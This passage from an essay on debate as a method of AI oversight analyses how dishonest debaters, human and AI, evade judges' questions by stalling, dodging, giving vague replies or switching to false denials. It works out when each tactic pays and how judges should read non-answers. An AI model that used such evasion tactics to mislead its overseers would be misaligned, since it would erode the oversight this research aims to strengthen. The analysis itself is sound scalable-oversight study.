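One of these debates was about the story "The Avenger". The debaters disagreed about whether Robert, the narrator, feels emotional about killing a man named Peter or whether cold logic has won him over completely. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert saying that something inside him was dead, and later calling himself a being of logic. The judge thought the honest debater's case was weak and relied too much on the start of the story. The judge wrote that they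 wouldn't normally decide after one round but expected no follow-up, and finished at 70% for the wrong answer.

The judge stopped without asking any questions, so the dishonest debater had nothing to evade. A calibrated judge who is 70% confident can still gain 0.88 bits from learning the truth, so another round would have been worthwhile if it was expected to provide at least 6% of that. The judge could have used that round to ask the dishonest debater to explain the tear.

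Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule did not count. If so, the 0.05 penalty per round understated the burden on judges, and stalling could work by making the debate tedious. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change in the judge's preferred answer, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. An extra round would give the opponent a chance to reply, though a stalling debater could waste that round too.

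### Slow replies

A debater can also delay by taking a long time to write. Participants in the New York University experiment could take their turns whenever they liked, although the researchers asked them to work at roughly the same time during set hours each week.

The interface held back both speeches until the slower debater had finished, so the judge could notice that a round had taken a long time but not which debater was responsible. This kept the dishonest debaters' slower writing from giving them away, but it also means we can't tell from the experiment whether judges would have treated slow replies as evasive. In consultancy, the judge waits for only one speech, so holding speeches back in this way can't disguise a slow reply.

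### The last round

Judges can follow up on an evasion only if another round remains. In a debate with three fixed rounds and questions between them, a judge can repeat a question that a debater dodged in the second round, but not one dodged in the third. The follow-up is also easy to dodge, so the threat of asking again works only if the judge is willing to hold the final non-answer against the debater.

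An unknown ending gives the debater more to worry about. Take the invented figures from the freighter example, where admitting the truth leaves the dishonest debater's answer at 20% and a dodge leaves it at 40%. Suppose that there is a probability *r* that the judge continues and forces the truth out. If a late admission also leaves the answer at 20%, dodging can't do worse than admitting the truth at once, and does better whenever the judge might stop. If the judge holds the delay against the debater and drops to 10%, dodging is better only if

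−1.32(1 − *r*) − 3.32*r* > −2.32,

which means that *r* has to be below 0.5. On these figures, the judge has to follow up at least half the time and also treat a late admission more harshly than a prompt one.

Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always have to argue as if another turn might follow. They think this pressure may partly explain why their debates helped judges when earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, with only one or two turns, did not. But judges in the earlier experiments could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so the number of turns is only one possible reason for the difference.

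Even when the number of rounds isn't fixed, one debater speaks last. After the opening statements in the New York University debates, debater A always wrote before debater B, so a judge who stopped after reading both gave A no chance to point out that B had dodged a question. Kovařík and Carey show that in their model the second speaker never does worse than the first, and can do much better when the judge's final belief depends on the order. They suggest swapping the order as a test, because a debate whose result then changes a lot is probably a poor guide to the truth.

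Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in every round, because earlier work had found that judges could be biased towards the second speaker. This treats the two sides equally, but neither debater can respond to the other's final statement, so if that statement avoids the question, the judge has to notice without help.

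## What a judge should infer from a non-answer

A judge can't see why a debater left a question unanswered, but can still learn something from the fact. If dishonest debaters leave questions unanswered more often than honest ones do, every non-answer is some evidence of dishonesty. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a behaviour is from a dishonest debater than from an honest one. The judge multiplies the odds by this ratio:

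odds of dishonesty after the reply = odds before × likelihood ratio.

### One non-answer in consultancy and in debate

Suppose dishonest debaters leave 40% of pointed questions unanswered and honest debaters leave 20% (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of a non-answer in favor of dishonesty is then 0.4/0.2 = 2.

A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the probability of dishonesty starts at 50%. Dishonest consultants give a non-answer 40% of the time and honest consultants 20% of the time, so one non-answer raises the probability to 67%. A straight answer lowers it to 43%.

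In a debate exactly one debater is dishonest, so either debater's behavior is evidence about both. Suppose the judge asks debaters A and B one pointed question each.

| What the judge sees | Probability if A is dishonest | Probability if B is dishonest | Chance that A is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A fails to answer | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 73% |
| Only B fails to answer | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 27% |
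| Neither answers | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 50% |
| Both answer | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 50% |

When only one debater evades, the non-answer counts for more than it does in consultancy because the opponent's straight answer is also evidence. If the judge had questioned only A, the figure would be 67% again. Even at 73%, a judge who always ruled against the only debater to evade would be wrong 27% of the time.

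The table assumes that once we know which debater is dishonest, whether one answers is independent of whether the other does. Real debates may well break this assumption, since a confusing story could leave both debaters unable to answer. Lone non-answers would then be rarer but stronger evidence of dishonesty, and if honest debaters failed to answer only when their opponents also failed, a lone non-answer would prove that the debater who gave it was dishonest. If the two debaters never failed together, the figure would drop to 67%. The table also assumes that both debaters face equally hard questions. A judge who saves the hardest questions for the debater they already doubt will see more non-answers from that debater, whoever is honest.

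A non-answer is evidence of dishonesty only if dishonest debaters give non-answers more often than honest ones. If honest debaters also left 40% of questions unanswered, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, and the judge should keep the probability of dishonesty at 50% in either format. The strength of the evidence depends on this ratio, so even common non-answers can be weak evidence. If dishonest consultants left 80% of questions unanswered and honest ones 60%, one non-answer would raise the probability of dishonesty only to 57%.

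Averages also hide differences between questions. If dishonest debaters avoid an easy question 30% of the time and honest ones only 3%, a non-answer should raise the judge's estimate of the chance of dishonesty from 50% to 91%. If the rates on a muddled question are 60% and 50%, the estimate should rise only to 55%. The starting estimate should also reflect earlier evidence. A judge with good reason to put the chance of dishonesty at 20% should raise it to 33% after a non-answer that is twice as likely to come from a dishonest debater as from an honest one, and still favour that debater.

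Two non-answers from the same consultant would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, but only if they were independent. A consultant who has lost track of the plot will fail both questions about it, whichever side they are on.

Overreacting to a non-answer lowers a judge's expected score under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used. A judge with no other evidence who moves to 73% after a single non-answer can expect a score of −0.85, compared with −1 for staying at 50%. A judge who treats the non-answer as a confession and moves to 99% can expect −1.82. Any credence above about 89% does worse on average than ignoring the non-answer.

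By the same figures, asking each debater one question is worthwhile just to see who answers. It gains about 0.068 bits on average, slightly more than the 0.05 that the rule deducts for a round. Asking a consultant one question gains about 0.035, so it is worth a round only if the content of the reply also helps.

### The economists' case for assuming the worst

On these figures a non-answer is weak evidence. Economists have described conditions under which it would be conclusive.

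Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer and wants to sell as much of it as possible. The salesman can withhold facts or describe them vaguely but can't say anything false, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the falsehood or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

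Suppose the product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the salesman can prove it at no cost. If every salesman kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3. Salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by proving it. Once they do, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so salesmen with a 3 speak up. The average among those still silent is then 1.5, so salesmen with a 2 speak up as well. Only salesmen with a 1 stay quiet, so buyers can infer the product's quality from silence.

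Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman could always report exactly what he knows, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives can't overestimate on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't be too high either, so the buyer's estimate is the same as if the salesman had reported everything he knows.

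The argument covers vague replies too. If a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer suspects the product doesn't exceed it by much. A judge can likewise take the reading of a vague reply that helps the debater least. When the dishonest debater in the freighter story says the tanks were nearly empty but doesn't say when, the judge should assume the captain didn't yet know.

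Suppose the judge asks the dishonest debater for a certified quote showing that the captain knew about the fuel before turning back. A debater who had such a quote would gain by producing it, so failing to produce one suggests that it doesn't exist.

An inference from a non-answer is about the fact in question, not about which debater is honest. For example, the honest debater might be arguing that the captain turned back to rescue a crew when the judge asks whether the tanks were nearly empty. They were, which is awkward for that argument. If the debater avoids the question, the judge would be right to conclude that the tanks were low, but wrong to conclude that the ship turned back because of them. The truth about a single point can hurt either side's case, so even a correct inference about that point may leave the main question open.

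The buyer also has to act on the suspicion. Milgrom describes another outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Milgrom sets this outcome aside because a real buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise information. But a judge who lets every non-answer pass comes close to producing it, because debaters then have little reason to answer.

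### Why an honest debater might still not answer

Milgrom's buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that check, a speaker with bad news can pass for one who has no news. Milgrom mentioned this case but didn't pursue it. Ronald Dye modeled it in 1985, using company managers and investors who can't tell whether a manager has learned anything. Managers reveal good news and keep quiet about bad news, but investors can't assume the worst from silence because some silent managers know nothing.

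A small calculation shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose a fact is equally likely to help or hurt a consultant, who knows it with probability *k* and proves it whenever it helps. After a non-answer, the probability that the fact hurts the consultant is

0.5/(1 − 0.5*k*) = 1/(2 − *k*).

If the consultant is certain to know the fact, this probability is 100%, as in Milgrom's argument. It is 77% if *k*, the probability that the consultant knows, is 0.7, and it stays at 50% if the consultant never knows.

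In the New York University experiment, the debaters had the whole story in front of them, so *k* should have been high. It was probably below 1, because the stories were long and debaters misread them or took over a debate from someone else. Debates about a large body of research would be harder, and "I don't know" would be more believable in them, since possibly no debater knows whether a particular result exists.

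In a debate, a fact that hurts one debater helps the other, who has a reason to reveal it. Suppose each debater independently knows the fact with probability 0.7 and has room to quote it. The fact then stays hidden in only 30% of debates, compared with 65% of consultancies. When neither debater mentions it, the most likely reason is that the debater it would help doesn't know it, and by symmetry the judge can't infer from the silence which side it favors. The judge therefore depends less on interpreting silence correctly in a debate, because the fact itself comes out more often.

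Limited space also gives debaters an innocent reason to leave things out. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones that fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one shown, which is much milder than assuming they are terrible. But if the salesman shows fewer facts than the buyer could take in, the buyer assumes the worst about the missing ones.

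The quote limit in the New York University experiment is a constraint of this kind, so a judge shouldn't hold it against debaters that they leave most of the story unquoted. A direct request is different, because the debater can use the allowance to answer it. When the dishonest debater in the Pashkov debate used a whole turn's allowance to quote other lines, the judge could infer, by Milgrom's reasoning, that the requested lines would help that debater no more than the ones quoted. The limit doesn't excuse a debater who fails to produce the evidence and leaves the allowance unused.

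The disclosure argument also fails when the debater can't tell what the judge is asking. "Did the captain know about the fuel?" could mean before the order to turn back or at any point in the story. An honest debater who says "no", meaning before the order, lets the opponent quote the later scene and call the answer a lie. It is then sensible to ask which time the judge means, but this delays the answer whichever side does it. The judge can recover most of what a non-answer would reveal by naming the time and asking again, since a debater who still doesn't answer can't blame the wording.

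Everything so far also assumes that the judge has noticed the non-answer. Experiments on how people listen to dodged questions show that the judge may well miss it.

### From evasion to denial

A judge can't treat the invented rates of 40% for dishonest debaters and 20% for honest ones as fixed, because they describe debaters whose judges may not have been paying attention to non-answers. Once judges begin to punish non-answers, dishonest debaters have a reason to say something false instead. If half of those who would have avoided the question switch to a false answer, their rate of non-answers falls to 20%, the same as the honest debaters', and non-answers no longer help the judge tell the two groups apart. If more than half switch, a non-answer becomes a sign of honesty.

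*The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (Seidmann and Stein, 2000) makes a similar argument about criminal suspects. It argues that the right to silence protects innocent suspects as well as guilty ones, because it gives the guilty an alternative to lying. A guilty suspect who expects the police to uncover a lie will prefer to keep quiet if silence carries no penalty. Without that option, more guilty suspects would invent a story. Juries that know this would put less trust in any story without supporting evidence, which would hurt innocent suspects who have told the truth but can't prove it.

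In a model by Leshem, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, the innocent benefit more directly, because silence is safer than speaking for them too. An honest debater with a shaky memory of the story is in a similar position, because "I don't know" is safer than a guess the opponent can disprove, provided the judge doesn't punish that answer.

England offers a partial test, because the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allowed courts to draw conclusions from a suspect's silence under police questioning. Seidmann and Stein compare two studies at the same eight police stations, one of 1,785 suspects before the change and one of 1,227 afterwards. The share who answered no questions fell from 10% to 6%, and the share who refused to answer only some fell from 13% to 10%. Confessions did not change significantly. The proportion of silent suspects had been rising in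 the years before the Act, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the fall.

Seidmann and Stein conclude that suspects switched from silence to lies that cleared them. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they don't show whether the extra statements were false. Some may have come from innocent people who would previously have kept quiet. Some police officers described the change as a rise in "the flannel factor" (flannel is British slang for evasive talk). Punishing open silence may therefore produce vague answers as well as false ones, leaving a debate judge with evasions that are harder to spot.

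*Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) uses game theory to explain why truth-tellers give precise details while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. If a judge insists on details, a dishonest debater must either give an obvious non-answer or make a claim that someone could disprove.

Which one they choose depends on the risk of exposure. In the earlier freighter example, a non-answer left the dishonest debater's answer at 40%, and lying was the better choice if the chance of exposure, *q*, was below about 0.16. Now suppose the judge treats a lone non-answer as the table above recommends and drops the dishonest answer to 27%, a score of −1.87. The scores for a successful and an exposed lie are the same as before, so lying is better if

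−0.74(1 − *q*) − 4.32*q* > −1.87,

which holds whenever *q* is below about 0.32. The effect of punishing non-answers then depends on the opponent:

- **Exposure is unlikely (below 0.16).** The dishonest debater was going to lie anyway. The punishment falls only on honest debaters who fail to answer.
- **Exposure is moderately likely (0.16 to 0.32).** The dishonest debater switches to lying, and on average scores worse than when judges tolerated non-answers.
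- **Exposure is more likely than that.** The dishonest debater still avoids the question and pays for it.

So punishing evasion helps the judge only if someone can expose the denials that replace it. This favours debate, where an opponent can expose them. In consultancy, *q* will often be low, and judging non-answers harshly may do more harm than good.

Opponents don't always expose a false answer, though. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates between people that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Some false answers are also harder to disprove than others. One quote is enough to disprove the claim that the story never mentions a fact, but the opponent would have to show that a line doesn't exist anywhere in the story to disprove the claim that the engineer reported the fuel shortage that morning. The opponent has to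 ask for the quote instead, and the judge must again decide what to infer if the debater doesn't supply it.

### How courts treat evasive answers

In American civil cases, each side can question the other before trial. Under Rule 37(a)(4) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), an evasive or incomplete answer "must be treated as a failure to disclose, answer, or respond", so a party gains nothing by sending irrelevant text instead of leaving the answer blank.

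The rule lets the questioner ask the court to order an answer, after first trying in good faith to get one without the court's help. The side that loses this dispute normally pays the other's costs, unless its position was "substantially justified". The rule doesn't tell the court to assume that the hidden answer is damaging, but if a party disobeys the order, the court may take the disputed facts as established against it. The court draws this strong inference only after a clear question, a chance to explain and a direct order, when most innocent explanations are no longer plausible.

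The same rules also cover the switch to denial. A party can ask the other side to admit a particular fact, and silence for 30 days counts as admitting it. Someone who claims not to know must state that they have made a reasonable inquiry and still can't say. Someone who refuses to admit a fact that the other side later proves normally has to pay the cost of proving it. A debater who says "I couldn't work it out" has no comparable duty to say where they looked.

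English criminal law is more cautious. Section 34 of the 1994 Act applies when defendants rely at trial on a fact that they didn't mention to the police but "could reasonably have been expected to mention". The jury may then draw "such inferences from the failure as appear proper". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Adverse Inferences* explains that refusing to answer isn't enough by itself to justify an inference. Section 34 is mainly aimed at the "ambush defence", a story that the defendant produces only once the police can no longer test it. The equivalent in a debate is a debater who is vague about the fuel when the judge first asks but gives a confident account of it in the last round.

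The exceptions to section 34 resemble those in the economists' argument. Courts can't draw the inference if the suspect didn't know the fact at the time. In one case, the police questioned a man about an alleged rape but asked about the wrong date, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have been allowed to count his silence against him. Confusion, illness and shock can also justify silence. So can receiving too little information from the police for a solicitor to give useful advice.

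In a 2007 judgment summarised in New Law Journal's *Criminal evidence* (2007), Lord Justice Hughes told magistrates to identify the fact that the defendant left out, consider the explanation for leaving it out, and only then decide whether guilt is the proper inference. A debate judge can ask for an explanation with one extra question, although a dishonest debater may invent one.

Section 38 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* also bars courts from convicting anyone "solely on an inference" from silence. Debate judges can't adopt that rule as it stands. An English jury acquits if it remains unsure, but a debate judge has to put a probability on each answer, and ruling out one debater's answer means accepting the other's. If a non-answer is the only difference between the two sides, and the invented rates are right, the judge should give a probability of 73%.

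## Whether people notice a dodged question

Most research on whether people notice a dodged question uses political interviews and debates, or the conference calls in which company managers take questions about their results.

### Answering a similar question

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) describes four experiments with a mock political debate, each with 243 to 333 participants. The second speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but the researchers varied the question before it. Some participants heard a question about health care, which he answered, and others heard one about illegal drug use, which he dodged by talking about a related subject. In the second experiment, a third group heard a question about the War on Terror, a subject much less related to health care.

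Afterwards, each listener chose from four options the question they thought the second speaker had been asked. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener picked the right one. When he had answered the question he was asked, 78% to 95% of listeners remembered it, depending on the group. Far fewer did when he was asked about drugs but answered the question about health care.

| Listeners who heard the question about drugs | Share who remembered it |
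|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no special instructions | 39% |
| Experiment 1, attending to whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Experiment 1, attending to whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Experiment 2, audio only | 54% |
| Experiment 3, video | 67% |
| Experiment 4, question not on screen | 39% |
| Experiment 4, question on screen during the answer | 88% |

In the first experiment, 40% of those who heard the dodge said that the question had been about health care, which was the topic of the answer. They had apparently mistaken the answer's topic for the question's, rather than simply forgotten the question.

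Listeners given no instructions were about as bad at noticing the dodge as those told to focus on whether they liked the speakers. Rogers and Norton infer from this that people normally listen to form an impression of the speaker, which leaves less attention for checking whether the answer fits the question. Interest in politics didn't seem to help, as people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election missed the dodge as often as people who hadn't.

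The size of the effect is uncertain. Experiments 1, 3 and 4 used the same video of the dodge, yet the share who remembered the question without any help ranged from 39% to 67%. Memory is also an indirect measure of noticing, because someone could remember the question about drugs and still think that the speaker had dealt with it. And with four options, a listener who remembers nothing will be right a quarter of the time. If everyone who had forgotten guessed evenly, a result of 39% would mean that only

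(0.39 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 19%

had really remembered.

The distant question was harder to dodge. When the speaker answered a question about terrorism by talking about health care, 70% remembered the question, compared with 82% when he answered what he was asked, a difference that could be due to chance. A debater who wants to avoid a question therefore does better to stay close to its topic, as the dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" tried to do.

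### What the dodge costs the speaker

In the second and third experiments, listeners also rated how trustworthy, likeable, honest and capable the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 6. In the second experiment, his average was 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked and 3.28 when he answered a similar one, which was not a significant drop. His average fell significantly, to 2.75, when he answered an unrelated question.

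Among people who heard the unrelated answer, those who remembered the question rated him much lower than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.49). Among people who heard the similar answer, remembering the question made no detectable difference (0.08). So about half of that group remembered the question and apparently didn't hold his answer against him. Perhaps they thought health care was a fair thing to bring up in response to a question about drugs. A debate judge could likewise remember the question and still accept a reply that is merely on the same subject.

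The third experiment added a speaker who answered the right question in the same words as before, but with plenty of pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated him 2.78, well below the 3.24 they gave the speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question. Written debates remove the hesitations, but the result is still a reason to be careful about judging people by how an answer sounds, because the only speaker marked down for his delivery had answered the question.

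A newer experiment with investors, *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls*, had broadly similar results. Investors didn't notice when an answer addressed a different question. They noticed a common type of open non-answer but drew no clear conclusion from it. The experiment also tested a suspicious state of mind, in which investors suspended judgment, searched for information on both sides and considered other plausible explanations. Investors who thought this way were better at telling both kinds of evasion from proper answers, and they didn't mark down adequate answers.

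That matters because more suspicion could easily have made investors distrust everyone. A judge who simply expects debaters to be evasive would think less of good and bad answers alike, and would learn nothing from the difference between them.

### Underestimating what silence hides

A judge who notices a non-answer can still draw too mild a conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game based on the economists' disclosure argument. One player, the sender, had private information and could reveal or withhold it. If the sender withheld it, the other player, the receiver, had to act without it.

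Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the argument implies that they would end up revealing almost everything. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what silent senders were hiding, at least until they had repeated feedback.

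The earlier example of the salesman, whose product has a quality from 1 to 5, shows how this can last. Suppose buyers assume a quality of 2.5 when he says nothing. Salesmen with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying quiet, and the rest state their quality. The true average among the silent is 1.5, so buyers overestimate these products by one point on average. No salesman has a reason to change, so the mistake continues until buyers learn the quality of what they bought.

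Feedback in a debate may be too weak to correct a judge who underreacts to non-answers. If a consultant's non-answer should raise the probability of dishonesty from 50% to 67%, but the judge raises it only to 55%, the judge loses about 0.04 bits on average under the scoring rule in the New York University experiment. That loss is hard to notice amid the normal variation between verdicts, yet a dishonest consultant gains about 0.45 bits from the same mistake. The judge might also learn at the end which answer was right without learning what a particular non-answer was hiding. Players in a disclosure game can learn more clearly because they can see the hidden information itself.

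### Evasive answers and disliked speakers

A viewer who calls a politician evasive may be reacting to the answer or to the politician. David Clementson, a communication researcher, has tried to separate the two. *Politicians* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which he showed people an interview with an actor playing a politician of no stated party. Depending on the version, the politician answered every question or dodged one, either by switching topics or with a curt "no comment". Both dodges made the politician seem less trustworthy to 200 students and to 200 older Americans (average age 57).

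So a single dodge can damage a speaker whom viewers have no reason to dislike. In the second experiment by Rogers and Norton, answering a similar question instead of the one asked did the speaker almost no harm. These results seem to conflict, but viewers notice an open refusal much more easily, and some changes of topic are more abrupt than others.

Even with this neutral politician, viewers' own politics affected what they noticed. Stronger Republicans were less likely to notice the refusal, while committed supporters of both parties were more likely than unaligned viewers to notice the change of topic. Clementson's further analysis suggested that noticing a dodge lowered trust and that low trust made people more likely to notice one. That analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between videos, because the researchers could choose which interview viewers watched but not how much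 viewers trusted the politician.

Clementson then gave the politician a party affiliation in a study of 618 partisan voters. Voters from the opposing party considered him more deceptive whether or not he had dodged a question, while voters from his own party identified with him more and found his responses more relevant. In a study of 202 people, viewers who did not identify with the politician considered him deceptive when he dodged because the dodge seemed irrelevant.

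These studies measured how deceptive and relevant viewers found replies, which is not quite the same as whether the politician answered. But relevance is close to what a judge has to assess, and if viewers find replies from their own side more relevant, a supporter and an opponent can interpret the same non-answer differently.

In survey experiments, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) varied how precisely candidates stated their positions. Vagueness didn't put voters off on average and may have attracted some. Partisans gave vague candidates from their own party a similar benefit of the doubt and were optimistic about where they stood. These candidates were not dodging questions, though, so the result applies best to debaters who stay vague and let the judge fill in the details.

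A judge deciding why a spaceship turned back has no party to defend, which should make this bias much smaller. But the judge usually favours one answer after the opening statements, and may read replies that support it more generously. Asked when the captain found out, a debater might reply that "the tanks were nearly empty". A judge who thinks a fuel shortage is 80% likely to be the reason might accept that reply, while one who thinks it 20% likely might call it a dodge. If so, the judge counts the same evidence twice, first to form an opinion and then to decide which replies are evasive.

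### How often company managers don't answer

What listeners can infer from a non-answer also depends on how often speakers give one for ordinary reasons. In *Non-answers during conference calls*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) measured the rate of non-answers in 2,017,404 pairs of questions and answers from American companies' calls between 2002 and 2015. Their program searched managers' answers for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers" and "I don't know".

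About 11% of answers contained one, and the rate was stable over time. An average call had about 35 answers, so a manager typically gave three or four non-answers in it. Refusals made up most of them, at 8.2% of answers, while managers said they were unable to answer in 3.6% and offered to discuss the matter after the call in 0.2%. (Some answers fall into more than one group.)

Gow and colleagues tested the program on 500 answers that people had already labelled. It caught 79% of the non-answers, but only 59% of the answers it flagged actually contained one. Together with its overall accuracy of 89%, these figures imply that 71 of the 500 answers (about 14%) contained a non-answer, and that the program flagged 95 answers and was right about 56 of them. The labels covered only open non-answers. The program wasn't built to catch evasions like that of the head of Adobe, who kept talking about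 another product when an analyst asked him about high software prices in Australia.

Nobody checked whether these managers were honest, so 11% can't be taken as the rate among honest debaters. But many had reasons not to answer other than hiding a lie. Managers were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to leave a question unanswered if it was about products, and the gap was larger where competition was stronger, since rivals can listen to the calls. They were also less willing to discuss future performance shortly before raising money, when a wrong forecast could lead to a lawsuit.

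In the later version of the paper, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2023) also report that questions drew more non-answers when they were negative, uncertain or complex, or when they asked for greater detail. A debate judge who presses a doubtful debater is likely to ask such questions.

Open non-answers were only weakly related to a company's future profits. After controlling for current results, size and other differences, Gow and colleagues found that companies with future profits one standard deviation higher had a non-answer rate 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower. If the difference is 0.4 points, the rate would be about 11.4% for companies one standard deviation below the average and 10.6% for companies one standard deviation above it. Hearing one non-answer would therefore raise a listener's estimate that the company is the less profitable kind from 50% to only about 52%.

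The program's errors probably hide part of the difference, and averaging over all questions hides more of it. In the 2023 version, managers tended not to answer questions about performance, but this tendency was weaker when the news was good. A manager's refusal to discuss this year's sales may therefore be evidence about those sales, even if readers can learn almost nothing about the company from its overall rate of refusals.

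Professional investors react to these refusals. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking examines 1.2 million answers, finds that a company's share price falls after its managers dodge questions or give muddled answers, and attributes the fall to investors' dislike of uncertainty. Some of the fall could instead come from trouble the company was already in, since analysts are likely to ask awkward questions at such times. Still, these listeners, who know the subject and have money at stake, react to open non-answers more than the experiments with ordinary viewers would suggest.

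Debaters don't have rivals listening for trade secrets or lawyers worrying about forecasts, so they have fewer good reasons to refuse. On the other hand, they may misread a story or run out of characters. If an honest debater failed to answer 11% of questions, independently each time, the chance of at least one non-answer in six questions would be

1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50%.

A judge who asks many questions should therefore expect to see a non-answer eventually, whichever side the debater is on.

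### Judges who can reread the question

Rogers and Norton's listeners heard each question once and couldn't go back. A judge in a written debate can usually scroll up, so they are more like the listeners who had the question on screen. Those listeners remembered it 88% of the time after a dodge, nearly as often as after a proper answer (95%). Rogers and Norton suspect that a vague caption such as "the economy" would help less, and could make a dodge look relevant.

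Reading also lets the judge compare the reply with the question line by line, as annotators do for datasets of political evasion. For *PolERo* (2026), a study of Romanian politicians, three annotators sorted answers into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent ones. All three agreed on 87.2% of the answers in the test set. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (a kappa of 0.98, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they had more trouble telling clear replies from ambivalent ones (0.85).

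The three annotators agreed less on how a politician had evaded. When they chose among nine finer categories, all three gave the same label for 69.6% of the answers. The hardest distinction (0.26) was between dodging and deflection, which differ in whether the speaker acknowledges the question before moving away from it. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a collection of 3,993 questions and answers from American presidential interviews, where annotators also disagreed about finer categories.

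That disagreement matters little to debate judges, because they need to know whether a debater answered the question, not which technique the debater used to avoid it. Ambivalent answers, which are neither clear replies nor clear refusals, are more of a problem because careful readers are most likely to disagree about them. Such answers were the most common kind in the American collection, and debaters have the same incentive as politicians to give them.

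The annotators also had an easier task than a judge. They only had to classify the answer, much like the listeners in the first experiment who were paying attention to whether the speakers answered. A judge has to follow two arguments, check quotes and decide who is right, and could easily move on once a reply looks relevant. Agreement among the annotators doesn't prove they were right, since three people can make the same mistake.

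Judges who write their own questions should remember them better than people watching a debate do, and they can ask again if something is missing. The listeners in these experiments could not write questions or ask them again. But asking again helps only after the judge notices the dodge or is at least unsure whether the debater answered.

### When an opponent points at the dodge

In a debate, the opponent can point out a dodged question to the judge, but opponents also have a reason to see evasion everywhere. Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don’t usually dodge tough questions* (2016) describes how Clementson searched 810 exchanges in 14 presidential debates from 1996 to 2012 for moments when one candidate accused the other of not answering. Clementson found 54, though the figures by party add up to 51. The accused candidate had strayed onto another subject at most 35%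 of the time, and had always said something about the topic of the question. Candidates often made the accusation while avoiding a question themselves.

This probably understates how often the accusations were justified. Clementson looked for changes of subject, but a candidate can stay on the subject without giving the requested information. The candidates also had little time for complicated questions, so some of the accused had run out of time. Even so, the count is a good reason not to treat an accusation as proof of evasion.

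Viewers can't reliably tell fair accusations of evasion from unfair ones. In *The power of political journalists as deception detectors*, a journalist accused a politician of evasion, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The 209 voters judged the accusation according to whether they thought journalists had a motive to deceive. In a second experiment with 259 voters, the politician's rejection of a false accusation generally made no difference, except to voters who thought his manner was either very deceptive or not deceptive at all. A judge reading text can't see a debater's manner, and would have to rely more on what the debater wrote.

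Accusations can still change what people believe. In *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion* (Clementson and Xie, 2020), 250 partisans watched a real interview with or without an accusation. Distrust developed through suspicion, which led viewers to see the message as deceptive. Whether they shared the politician's side also mattered. But an accusation can backfire. *Reaching across the aisle or feeding the base?* (Clementson and Fiore, 2023) found that voters trusted a politician more when the accuser was an interviewer from the other side.

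An opponent in an AI debate always has a motive to accuse the other side of dodging, so a judge has good reason to discount a bare complaint that "they still haven't answered". But unlike a television viewer, the judge doesn't have to decide whom to trust. The opponent can quote the question and say which part the reply leaves out, and the judge can check. If the judge asked when the captain found out about the fuel and the reply gives no time, the complaint is right whatever the opponent's motive.

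## How human judges treated evasive human debaters

Judges in the New York University experiment could keep repeating a dodged question if they accepted a small penalty for each extra round. Michael and colleagues found that judges still did better when a second debater was present, choosing the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 human consultancies.

The size of that gap is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 percentage points. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The team also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, so judges had less practice at it. Adjusting for differences in skill between judges barely changed the result, but that adjustment doesn't correct for the lack of practice.

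### Evidence that never reached the judge

Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. About half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, so about 19 succeeded. Judges made 25 mistakes in all consultancies, so about six involved honest consultants. Judges were therefore far more likely to believe a dishonest consultant than to reject an honest one.

Michael and colleagues concluded that in 13 of the mistaken consultancies (52%), the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These 13 made up about two thirds of the successful deceptions. Khan and colleagues later found the same problem in 74% of wrongly judged consultancies with AI consultants, so it isn't limited to student debaters.

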